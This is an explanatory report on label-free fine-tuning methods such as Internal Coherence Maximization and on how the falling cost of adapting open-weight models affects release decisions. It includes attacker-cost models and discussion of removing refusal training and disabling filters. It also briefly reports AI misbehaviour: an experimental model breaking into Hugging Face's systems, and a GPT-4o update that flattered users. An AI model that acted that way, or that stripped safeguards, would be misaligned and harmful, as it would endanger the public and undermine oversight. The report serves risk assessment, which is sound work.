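# Label-free fine-tuning and the risk of releasing open model weights

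## What open weights and fine-tuning are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually with far less data and computing than the original training. People who download a model's weights can use fine-tuning to change what the model does without the consent or knowledge of the company that built it. Fine-tuning has often depended on large sets of answers that people had written or marked, but several newer methods need few such answers or none. This matters to developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because they cannot undo the release.

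### Weights and training

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The computer stores the strength of each connection as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. When someone types a question, the computer combines the text with the weights, layer by layer, to work out which word is likely to come next. Nearly everything a language model can do is stored in its weights, and they are easy to copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives the size of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights as 14 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

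A model's weights start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over a vast amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research guided by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If asked to balance the chemical equation for rusting iron, it may give the answer, or it may add four more exercises, as a worksheet would.

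Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. A chat model has had further training on conversations, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Developers also use this stage for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but does not remove the underlying knowledge. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which models acquire most of their core knowledge earlier, during pre-training, and add that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

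Anyone who holds the weights can carry out more training with aims of their own. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies questions together with good answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and each attempt gets a score, either from people who compare answers or from a program that checks them. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, draws several attempts at the same question and rates each against the rest of its group:

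A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i. Suppose one of eight attempts balances the rust equation and scores 1, while the other seven score 0. Then A is about 2.6 for the correct attempt and about −0.4 for each of the others, so training makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely.

Reinforcement learning appears to change far fewer of a model's stored weights than supervised fine-tuning does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared released models before and after each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6 and 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent apparently unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, had earlier concluded that reinforcement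 learning really does train only 5 to 30 per cent of the network. Rounding accounts for much of this. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of the weights receive an update at every step, but an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's own size is lost when the computer rounds the number for use. Zhu and colleagues agree about the rounding, but they also find that reinforcement learning tends to change particular regions of the network. Either way, the number of altered weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

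Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes both methods cheaper. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two thin tables whose shared dimension, the rank, is small. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, one for every 256. It needs less memory to train and makes a small file to pass around. The saving need not cost much in results: Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which even adapters of rank 1 could match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

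### Labels and what they cost

A label is the correct answer, rating or preference that goes with a training example and comes from outside the model. For the rust equation,

4 Fe + 3 O₂ → 2 Fe₂O₃

the label is the set of numbers 4, 3 and 2. A school pupil can supply it, and a short program can check a model's attempt by counting the atoms on each side. Now suppose the question is why a student's crystals came out cloudy. No simple program can mark the answer, and a rater who has no chemistry cannot tell a sound explanation from a fluent wrong one. The trainer has to pay a chemist to read each attempt, perhaps a second chemist to settle the doubtful ones, and may need thousands of attempts marked in this way. Few people can do the work, and most of them have other jobs. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as highly labour-intensive, although artificially generated data is already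 reducing the labour.

Label-free fine-tuning does without the chemist. It uses task inputs, such as the questions, but no outside labels. The training signal comes from the model itself, from another model or from chance. (Random scores do improve some models, for reasons that researchers still dispute.)

### Three effects of fine-tuning

Imagine three chat models that all fail to balance the rust equation.

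The refusing model can answer chemistry questions, but its refusal training was too broad, so it turns down anything that mentions chemicals. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals, after which the model answers as well as it ever could. The trainer doesn't need to know any chemistry, because that knowledge is already in the weights.

The clumsy model has the skill too, and it attempts an answer, but it gives numbers without counting the atoms. Researchers call a skill a latent capability when the weights already support it but the model does not reliably show it when prompted. Getting the model to show the skill is called elicitation. A better prompt, a software tool, or fine-tuning on practice problems may be enough.

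The untaught model's pre-training data contained no chemistry. The model has no refusal to remove and no latent skill to elicit. Fine-tuning would have to teach it chemistry, so the trainer must find chemistry material and pay for enough training for the model to learn it.

These differences matter for risk when the example is a dangerous skill instead of the rust equation. Removing refusals exposes abilities that the developer could have measured before release by testing a version of the model that did not refuse. Elicitation can raise the model's score above the best the developer ever saw. Teaching adds something the released model lacked, which the trainer has to get from another source.

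The clumsy model and the untaught model can get the same test score, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) of OLMo, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Both solved 3.5 per cent of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. The same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, then raised one checkpoint's score to 8.5 per cent and the other's to 55 per cent.

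These figures come from the best runs, so they overstate what a trainer should expect from a single try. Even so, no one could have predicted such a wide gap between them from the starting scores. Those scores do not measure what Mao and colleagues call reachability, which is the best expected performance that a stated family of training methods can get from a model within a stated budget. A model has a different reachability for each combination of task, methods and budget, so a developer who reports that fine-tuning did not help has to say what kind of fine-tuning they tried and how much.

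How much fine-tuning can teach is less clear. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning matched that of OpenAI's o1-preview after supervised fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples. It says the most natural explanation is that the pre-trained weights already contained the ability. That seems right, since a thousand examples are very few for learning mathematics from scratch. The paper also argues that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that the model never acquired in pre-training. This is true almost by definition, but it leaves open whether further training could add the capability. With enough chemistry textbooks and a large enough budget, fine-tuning a model that never learned chemistry becomes more like continued pre-training. Casper and colleagues list adding harmful capabilities among the things that users can do to an open model. Whether fine-tuning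 can teach a model something new therefore depends partly on how much the trainer can spend.

A training run can also have more than one effect. A model that refuses to balance equations may start balancing them after being fine-tuned on cookery questions. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

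### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, and customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through the company's systems, where it can filter inputs and outputs and watch for misuse. The company can also check who its customers are, close their accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the training still happens on a service the company controls.

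Publishing the weights ends this control over the published model. The developer can also publish the filter, a separate program that runs beside the model, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable it. The developer can no longer monitor requests because it doesn't see them. Banning an account no longer stops someone from using the model either. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that Anthropic can shut down accounts, whereas nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model.

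Losing the ability to recall a model is the most serious of these, because it makes every other mistake permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues observe that it could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

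Once people have the weights, they can copy, modify, host and share them without the original developer seeing, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse. But a takedown does not stop a determined person who has kept a copy or can find one elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

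After release, the only safeguards left are those in the weights, namely the model's refusals and the gaps in its knowledge, and fine-tuning can change both.

An open-weight release is not necessarily open source. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to retrain a model, because the weights are enough to start from.

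Developers still have good reasons to release weights. People can run an open model on their own machines, which keeps sensitive data private, and can adapt it to languages and trades that large companies neglect. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Releasing weights also lets outside researchers examine the model directly and spreads control over a powerful technology beyond a few firms.

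A model's lack of restrictions is sometimes useful. Hall describes an example in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Any judgement about a release has to weigh the added risk against such benefits and take into account the models that people can already download.

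Bengio and colleagues note that open-weight models have safeguards that are easier to remove, that their use is harder to monitor, and that their release is irreversible. Developers should therefore test them by the methods they use for closed models and then test further, because bad actors can fine-tune what they download. How much further depends on what fine-tuning requires. A developer who assumes that eliciting a model's abilities takes thousands of expert labels may be falsely reassured by its poor answers if unlabeled questions would be enough. Yet easier elicitation would not make it easy to teach a model a subject it never learned, and refusals may be easy to remove however expensive labels are. Which of these three effects (eliciting existing abilities, teaching new ones or removing refusals) has become easier to achieve, and do release assessments account for the change?

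## How the cost of fine-tuning enters a release decision

Cheaper fine-tuning can raise the risk of an open-weight release because more people can afford to adapt the model, and those who could already afford it get more for their money. To judge how much this matters, a developer has to estimate who might misuse the model, how many of them can adapt it, how capable the adapted version is and how much harm follows. The developer then subtracts the harm that the same people could do without the release.

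### Estimating the added harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calculates risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to completion, and the harm that results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to cyberattacks and split the first term in two, which gives

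expected annual harm = N × F × P × H

N is the number of attackers, F the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H the damage from one success. Murray and colleagues estimated these factors for attackers with little or no help from AI, then for attackers who use it, and compared the expected harm. For seven of the nine kinds of attack they modelled, the leading AI systems of the time raised the expected harm.

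The number of attackers is one of the harder factors to estimate. When nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the attacks, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many people would attempt it, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

For an open-weight release, it helps to treat each group of potential attackers separately. Suppose the model changes a group's chance of success but not the number of attempts or the damage. The harm that the release adds through that group is then

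n × F × (P₁ − P₀) × H

where n is the number of attackers in the group who can get a suitably adapted model, P₁ is their chance of success with it, and P₀ is their chance with whatever else they could use. Adding up the groups gives the total. The cost of fine-tuning affects n, and the capability that fine-tuning can produce affects P₁.

AI developers and government institutes now regard a major terrorist attack with AI assistance as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026). But a model would help some groups more than others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors would gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and the physical work would still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can make better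 use of the same information. States already have more capability and may gain less in relative terms, although a modest gain could matter more where specialist staff and advanced laboratories can exploit it.

Budgets differ even more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. What plotters spent is only a rough guide to what they could have raised, but it suggests that a fine-tuning cost of $1 million would exclude most of them.

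The last term, P₀, also depends on the group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long each kind of actor would take to find a substitute, such as a stolen or rival model. If an actor finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the probability of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt), and the release adds that fraction of the model's full usefulness. The paper's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, so at one year the release adds about 39 per cent of the full amount. For an opportunist whose λ is close to zero, the release adds nearly the full amount. These rates are assumed rather than measured. Still, the people with the fewest alternatives often have the least money, so the cost of adaptation may stop the people who would gain most from a release.

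Cost also affects motive, which the formula leaves out. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) describe potential attackers who each expect a different net benefit from an attack. Cheaper fine-tuning raises that benefit across the group, so an attack becomes worthwhile for more of them. It also helps defenders, who can use adapted models to find and fix weaknesses. Chan and colleagues argue that the net effect favours attackers, but acknowledge substantial uncertainty about how the balance will change as models improve.

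### How far fine-tuning can take a model

P₁ depends on the model's reachability, not just on its present test score. Mao and colleagues define reachability formally as

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup_{A ∈ 𝔄} E_U [ J( A_B(θ₀; U) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ₀ is the starting model, which here means the published weights.
- A is a training procedure, and 𝔄 is the family of procedures that the definition allows. The family comes with limits on the inputs, the feedback, the weights that may change, how the trainer selects among results and when training stops.
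- B is the training budget. A release assessment would most usefully express it in money.
- U is the randomness in training, such as which answers the model happens to produce.
- A_B(θ₀; U) is the model that results from running procedure A within budget B.
- J is that model's score on the task.
- E_U is the average over the randomness, so one lucky run doesn't count for more than it should.
- sup, the supremum, is the lowest ceiling that no allowed procedure's average score exceeds. If one procedure is best, the supremum is its average score.

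The possible improvement is Reach_B(θ₀) − J(θ₀), the reachable score minus the present one.

Averages matter because training results vary. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo checkpoint four times with rewards for correct answers. The checkpoint scored 2.5 per cent on arithmetic problems before training, and the four trained models scored between 61.5 and 90.5 per cent. An attacker who wants the best of the four has to pay for all four runs and for a test to identify it. The definition can allow for this if the budget covers the extra runs and the test.

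The results of fine-tuning can differ greatly between tasks. With the same kind of reinforcement learning, an early OLMo pre-training checkpoint reached as high as 97.5 per cent on questions about a set of invented facts but only 8.5 per cent on arithmetic. A developer who finds that fine-tuning barely improves a model's chemistry therefore still knows little about how much it would improve the model's ability to program.

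No developer can measure the supremum directly, because that would mean trying every allowed procedure. Each procedure the developer tries gives only a lower bound, so testing can prove that the weights are dangerous but cannot rule it out. New methods also enlarge the family 𝔄, which can raise the supremum but never lower it. Even if nobody could make the weights dangerous for $20,000 at release, someone may therefore be able to do so for the same amount a year later.

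*A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, points out that the attacker chooses the budget after the release. It cites earlier advice that few plausible attackers could run 100 iterations of an attack but not 1,000.

The definition also gives the cost of adaptation. If k is the level of performance at which a model becomes dangerous, this cost is the smallest budget B for which Reach_B(θ₀) is at least k. Then n is the number of potential attackers who have that much money. A label-free method could lower the cost by training the model better or by leaving more of the budget for other things.

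### What the money pays for

The cost of adaptation has five parts:

cost = labels + task inputs + computing + expertise + checking

Label-free methods remove the cost of labels from fine-tuning. In 2023, Chan and colleagues listed machine-written training data as a way to make specialised datasets cheaper, although researchers then disagreed about whether such data improved models or just made their answers look better. The cost of labels also depends on who needs them. A software engineer would have to pay someone to mark a model's answers in microbiology, which a microbiologist could do alone.

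Label-free methods still need task inputs. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the company curated tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it used hacking challenges in an environment where the model could write and run code. An attacker without such tasks would have to collect or write them and also build the environment.

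The computing needed for fine-tuning has become cheaper for reasons unrelated to labels. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), running and modifying capable models takes less hardware because of small adapters and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Chan and colleagues cite a method from 2023 that combined the two and cut the memory needed for fine-tuning fifteenfold. However, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that running and fine-tuning the largest models still takes substantial computing and technical skill, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced actors.

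Expertise here means knowledge of how to train a model, not knowledge of the dangerous subject. One hypothetical attacker in the threat-actor taxonomy is a radicalised graduate microbiologist with less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. This person could supply labels and judge the results but would struggle to run the training. Removing the need for labels would therefore help them very little, and less than it would help someone who could train models but knew no biology.

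Finally, someone has to check whether the adapted model is any good. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, argues that open weights replace access fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance, evaluation and validation. It recommends comparing total costs at a fixed level of quality, because a cheaper model may produce more wrong answers that people must sort through. The same applies to a cheaper training method. If no program can mark the answers, an attacker who saves on expert labels during training may still have to pay an expert to check the model's answers afterwards, though a few hundred checks should cost less than thousands of labels.

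How much free labels save depends on what the fine-tuning is meant to do. They save little in removing refusals, because labels were never a large part of that cost. A small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, according to the *Framework*, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Free labels could save much more when the aim is to elicit a latent capability. They help less with teaching a model something new, because a list of unanswered questions usually doesn't contain the missing knowledge.

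### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 individuals each have $1,000 to spend on misusing a newly released model, 200 teams each have $50,000, and 5 organisations each have $2 million. All of them want to bring out the same dangerous skill in the model, and doing so would cost each of them the same amount.

| Cost of adaptation | Individuals able to pay | Teams able to pay | Organisations able to pay | Total |
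|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $400,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $20,000 | 0 | 200 | 5 | 205 |
| $500 | 10,000 | 200 | 5 | 10,205 |

The effect of label-free fine-tuning on the number of capable attackers depends on both the percentage saved and how close the original cost was to what people can afford. If the cost is $1 million and labels account for 60 per cent of it, a label-free method that works equally well saves $600,000. The remaining $400,000 is eight times the $50,000 a team can pay, so only the 5 organisations can adapt the model. Labels would have to make up at least 95 per cent of the original cost for the teams to afford it without them. If the original cost were $120,000, a saving of 60 per cent would reduce it to $48,000, and the number of capable attackers would rise from 5 to 205.

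Real budgets don't fall into three neat groups. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a protein-design model, cites a mathematical analysis by Sandberg and Nelson that assumes a power-law distribution of attackers, with many weak ones and few strong ones. A power law that closely fits the invented budgets is

number able to pay cost c = 10,000,000 / c, with c in dollars

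On this curve, 10 attackers can pay $1 million and 25 can pay $400,000, so free labels multiply the number of capable attackers by 2.5. In the three-group version, the number didn't change. Twenty-five is still far below the hundreds or thousands of attackers who would be capable if the cost were $20,000 or less.

Attackers can also share the cost of fine-tuning, and Chan and colleagues treat this as a separate hazard from the cost itself. Twenty of the teams could together raise $1 million. If fine-tuning cost $400,000, eight teams would be enough, and they would be easier to organise than twenty.

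The expected number of attacks a release adds is the number of capable attackers multiplied by how much the model raises each one's chance of a successful attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the adapted model raises that yearly chance by 2 percentage points for an organisation, 1 point for a team and 0.01 of a point for an individual. If fine-tuning costs $1 million, the release adds 0.1 expected attacks a year. At $20,000 it adds 2.1, and at $500 it adds 3.1. The drop from $20,000 to $500 multiplies the number of capable attackers by about fifty but raises the expected number of attacks by only about half, because the model helps each individual so little.

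Published estimates are not yet this detailed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks and multiplies it by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service. For open weights, it is 2 for all five of the paper's classes of attacker, from amateurs to states. Releasing the weights of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview therefore doubles the estimated harm, from $67.9 billion a year to $135.8 billion. Anterola and colleagues say that the factor is their own assumption and has no cited source. A single factor is a reasonable placeholder, but it cannot represent a fall in cost that adds thousands of amateur attackers and makes no difference to states.

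### When someone republishes the adapted model

Suppose one of the 5 organisations pays the $1 million and puts its adapted model online. The other 10,204 attackers can then download it without paying to adapt it themselves, though they still need enough hardware to run it, which may be a lot for a very large model. The *Framework* describes the same route, in which a professional team or well-resourced actor removes a model's safeguards and releases the result, and ordinary users download and run it.

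People already share models in this way after modifying them to stop refusing requests. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that a 2025 search of Hugging Face for two common names for such models found about 7,000. This is good evidence that people republish cheap modifications, but weaker evidence that they republish expensive ones, since a criminal group that had spent $1 million on giving a model a dangerous skill might prefer to keep the model to itself. However, Chan and colleagues expect people to build and share capable adapted models for legitimate reasons, and a university laboratory might publish a model for biologists without realising how someone else could use it.

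The original cost still affects how likely republication is. If each of n capable actors independently has a probability r of publishing the adapted model, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r at 1 per cent, the probability that at least one actor will pass the model on to everyone else is about 5 per cent for 5 actors and 87 per cent for 205. A fall in cost from $1 million to $20,000 therefore adds 200 attackers and also makes it likely that at least one will share the model.

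### What different tests can miss

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer tries before release to make its own model as capable as possible in a dangerous field. If the developer assumes a rich attacker and runs the test well, the result should be close to the model's capability ceiling, Reach_B(θ₀) for a large B. But the test doesn't show how little an attacker could spend and still reach the dangerous level. In the invented example, a successful test at $2 million would be consistent with 5, 205 or 10,205 capable attackers.

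An error in that number matters most when each extra attacker adds to the harm, as with fraud or ransomware. It matters less when a single attack would be intolerable or republication is likely, because even 5 capable attackers may then be too many. It doesn't matter if the ceiling is in fact below the dangerous level, because then nobody can make the model dangerous with the methods and budget in question, whatever labels cost.

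A developer who tests only the unmodified model can misjudge both the ceiling on its capability and the number of capable attackers. Such a test measures J(θ₀) and leaves out the improvement that fine-tuning could bring. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that testing a model's inputs and outputs is useful but does not let auditors assess the risks of modifying it. A developer who takes a low score to mean that nobody could misuse the model is also assuming that there are no capable attackers, without having checked what adaptation costs.

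This double error is most serious when the model's current score is safely below the dangerous level but fine-tuning could raise it above that level. If the unmodified model is already dangerous, the developer has enough reason to withhold it. If fine-tuning could not make the model dangerous, the low score leads to the right decision, although the developer cannot tell this from the score.

A developer can reduce both errors by measuring performance at several budgets, in the way that *A Few Steps Further* tracks a model's harmfulness and capability as an attacker keeps training. The developer should also record how much of each budget went on labels. If a test succeeds at $1 million, a label-free method would cut the cost to $400,000 if labels made up 60 per cent of it, but to $20,000, which all 200 teams could afford, if they made up 98 per cent.

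## Fine-tuning on labels the model writes itself

A trainer who cannot afford labels can have the model write them. A model can learn from its own answers because a base model that judges one claim at a time often does worse than its knowledge allows, and comparing its judgements across many claims can expose some of the errors. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). On some tests, training on ICM's labels worked about as well as training on true ones.

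### How the method works

ICM starts with a collection of claims that may be true or false, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. It searches for a set of True and False labels that, according to the model, predict one another well and don't contradict one another. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

Mutual predictability measures how easily the model can work out each label from all the others. The program puts the other claims and their labels in the prompt, adds the remaining claim, and records the probability that the model gives to that claim's label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

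P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and labels)

D is the whole labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is never above zero, and it gets closer to zero as the labels become more predictable. Labels predict one another well when they follow a concept the model has already learned, such as correctness in arithmetic, but not when they are random.

Mutual predictability has a trivial solution, though. If every label is True, the model will confidently predict True for each claim. ICM therefore also needs rules about which labels contradict each other. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be right, and "A is better than B" cannot be true if "B is better than A" is. The program counts the contradictions:

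I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here c is 1 if two labelled claims contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The overall score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability relative to the rules.

Take these four claims:

1. 6 × 7 is larger than 5 × 8.
2. 5 × 8 is larger than 6 × 7.
3. 9 × 4 is larger than 7 × 5.
4. 7 × 5 is larger than 9 × 4.

The products are 42, 40, 36 and 35, so claims 1 and 3 are true. The rule is that a claim and its reverse must have different labels. The table scores four possible sets of labels, using invented probabilities and α = 1.

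| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −4.42 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.4 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |

Four True labels are the most predictable set and would score highest without the rule. But the double sum counts each of their two contradictions twice, so they lose 4 points and the correct labels score highest. Reversing every correct label gives a set that also satisfies the rule and is just as regular. This set scores lower only because the model learned in pre-training what people usually mean by "True".

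Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, which makes the penalty for contradictions relatively small. In this example, the four Trues would score −25.1 and the correct labels −44.6. They found that maximising the score left many contradictions in practice too, so their search also repairs them directly.

The search has to be approximate. Four claims have only 16 possible sets of labels, but the number doubles with every claim added. ICM gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and then repeats these steps:

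1. Pick a claim, with or without a label. Unlabelled claims that the rules connect to labelled ones come up more often.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in the light of the other labels.
3. Check for contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try the combinations of labels that the rules allow and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the changes if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep them anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

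T, the temperature, starts at 10 and falls as the search continues, so the search becomes less likely to accept a lower score. A change that lowers U by 2 has an 82 per cent chance of acceptance at the first step and about a 21 per cent chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search avoid getting stuck, and returning to old claims lets it correct mistakes. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong in one test, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

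### How well it worked

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, using 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each of three tasks. In GSM8K verification, the model judges solutions to school maths problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that people may get wrong because of a common misconception. In Alpaca, it judges which of two responses to a request is more helpful and harmless. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the model judged correctly.

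| Training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| True labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Labels from crowd workers | – | – | 65.5 |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| ICM labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels scored within about one percentage point of models fine-tuned on true labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and they beat models fine-tuned on crowd workers' labels on Alpaca. The Alpaca result is less impressive than it looks because each crowd label used for training came from one person, and so was probably noisier than the test labels, which were the majority judgement of four people.

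The results may also be explained by the models having seen the benchmarks in pre-training. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out, because they had no access to Llama's training data. But they point out that they had changed the format of the questions and that the models scored close to chance before fine-tuning.

ICM also did well on a task that people find hard. The model had to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time. ICM reached about 80 per cent, as did fine-tuning on true labels. But a later study found that the untrained model scored about 75 per cent, so most of its advantage over people may not have come from ICM.

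These tasks all involve judging text, and a model that judges text well does not necessarily write well. To train a chatbot, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then trained a reward model, which scores answers, on those labels. They used its scores for reinforcement learning on Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's closed models. For comparison, they trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the results do not directly show which one people would prefer.

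In their online announcement of the paper, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues reported a more favourable result from an earlier version of the experiment, in which an assistant based on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. Similarly, reward models trained on 5,000 examples did slightly better with ICM's labels than with human labels on Haiku, but worse on Sonnet. A stronger model may be able to learn more from good labels. ICM still had a clear advantage where human labels were scarce. On Sonnet, 5,000 examples with ICM's labels beat 512 with human labels by 6 per cent.

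Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. A model may be able to detect whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the task connects this to quality. ICM can only find a concept that the model already associates with the question, which Wen and colleagues call a salient concept.

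### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested how much of this success depends on ICM's elaborate search. Using the same datasets, they measured how much each method closed the gap between an untrained model and one given true labels. If the untrained model scores 50 per cent and true labels raise this to 80, a method that reaches 77 has closed 90 per cent of the gap.

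Shrivastava and colleagues began by putting two example claims with random labels in the prompt. This closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between a prompt with no examples and a prompt with many true labels. Random labels contain no information about which claims are correct, but the examples still show the model what the task is and how to answer. On Alpaca, one example with a random label did almost as well as several with true labels. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61 per cent with random labels but reached about 68 per cent with true labels. Fine-tuning models on labels obtained in this way closed 62 to 96 per cent of the gap to fine-tuning on true labels.

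Their best simple method was bootstrapping with consistency. The model first labels some claims without examples. The trainer corrects contradictions by trusting the model's most confident judgement about each question, then puts a sample of the labelled claims in the prompt while the model labels new ones. After another round or so, the labels are ready for fine-tuning. The method closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap when used with prompting and 91 to 99 per cent when used with fine-tuning.

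Bootstrapping does not calculate mutual predictability, but it may increase it indirectly, because the model chooses each new label after seeing earlier ones. Fabien Roger, a co-author of both studies, commented under the ICM announcement that the follow-up work had made him more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential.

There is good evidence, however, that it matters whether labels fit together. Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, and the results got substantially worse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeats this comparison on two opinion surveys, and ICM's labels did better by about eight percentage points. On one survey, the labels with random errors were no better than having no examples. The most likely interpretation is that coherent labels are valuable but a trainer can get them without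 ICM's search.

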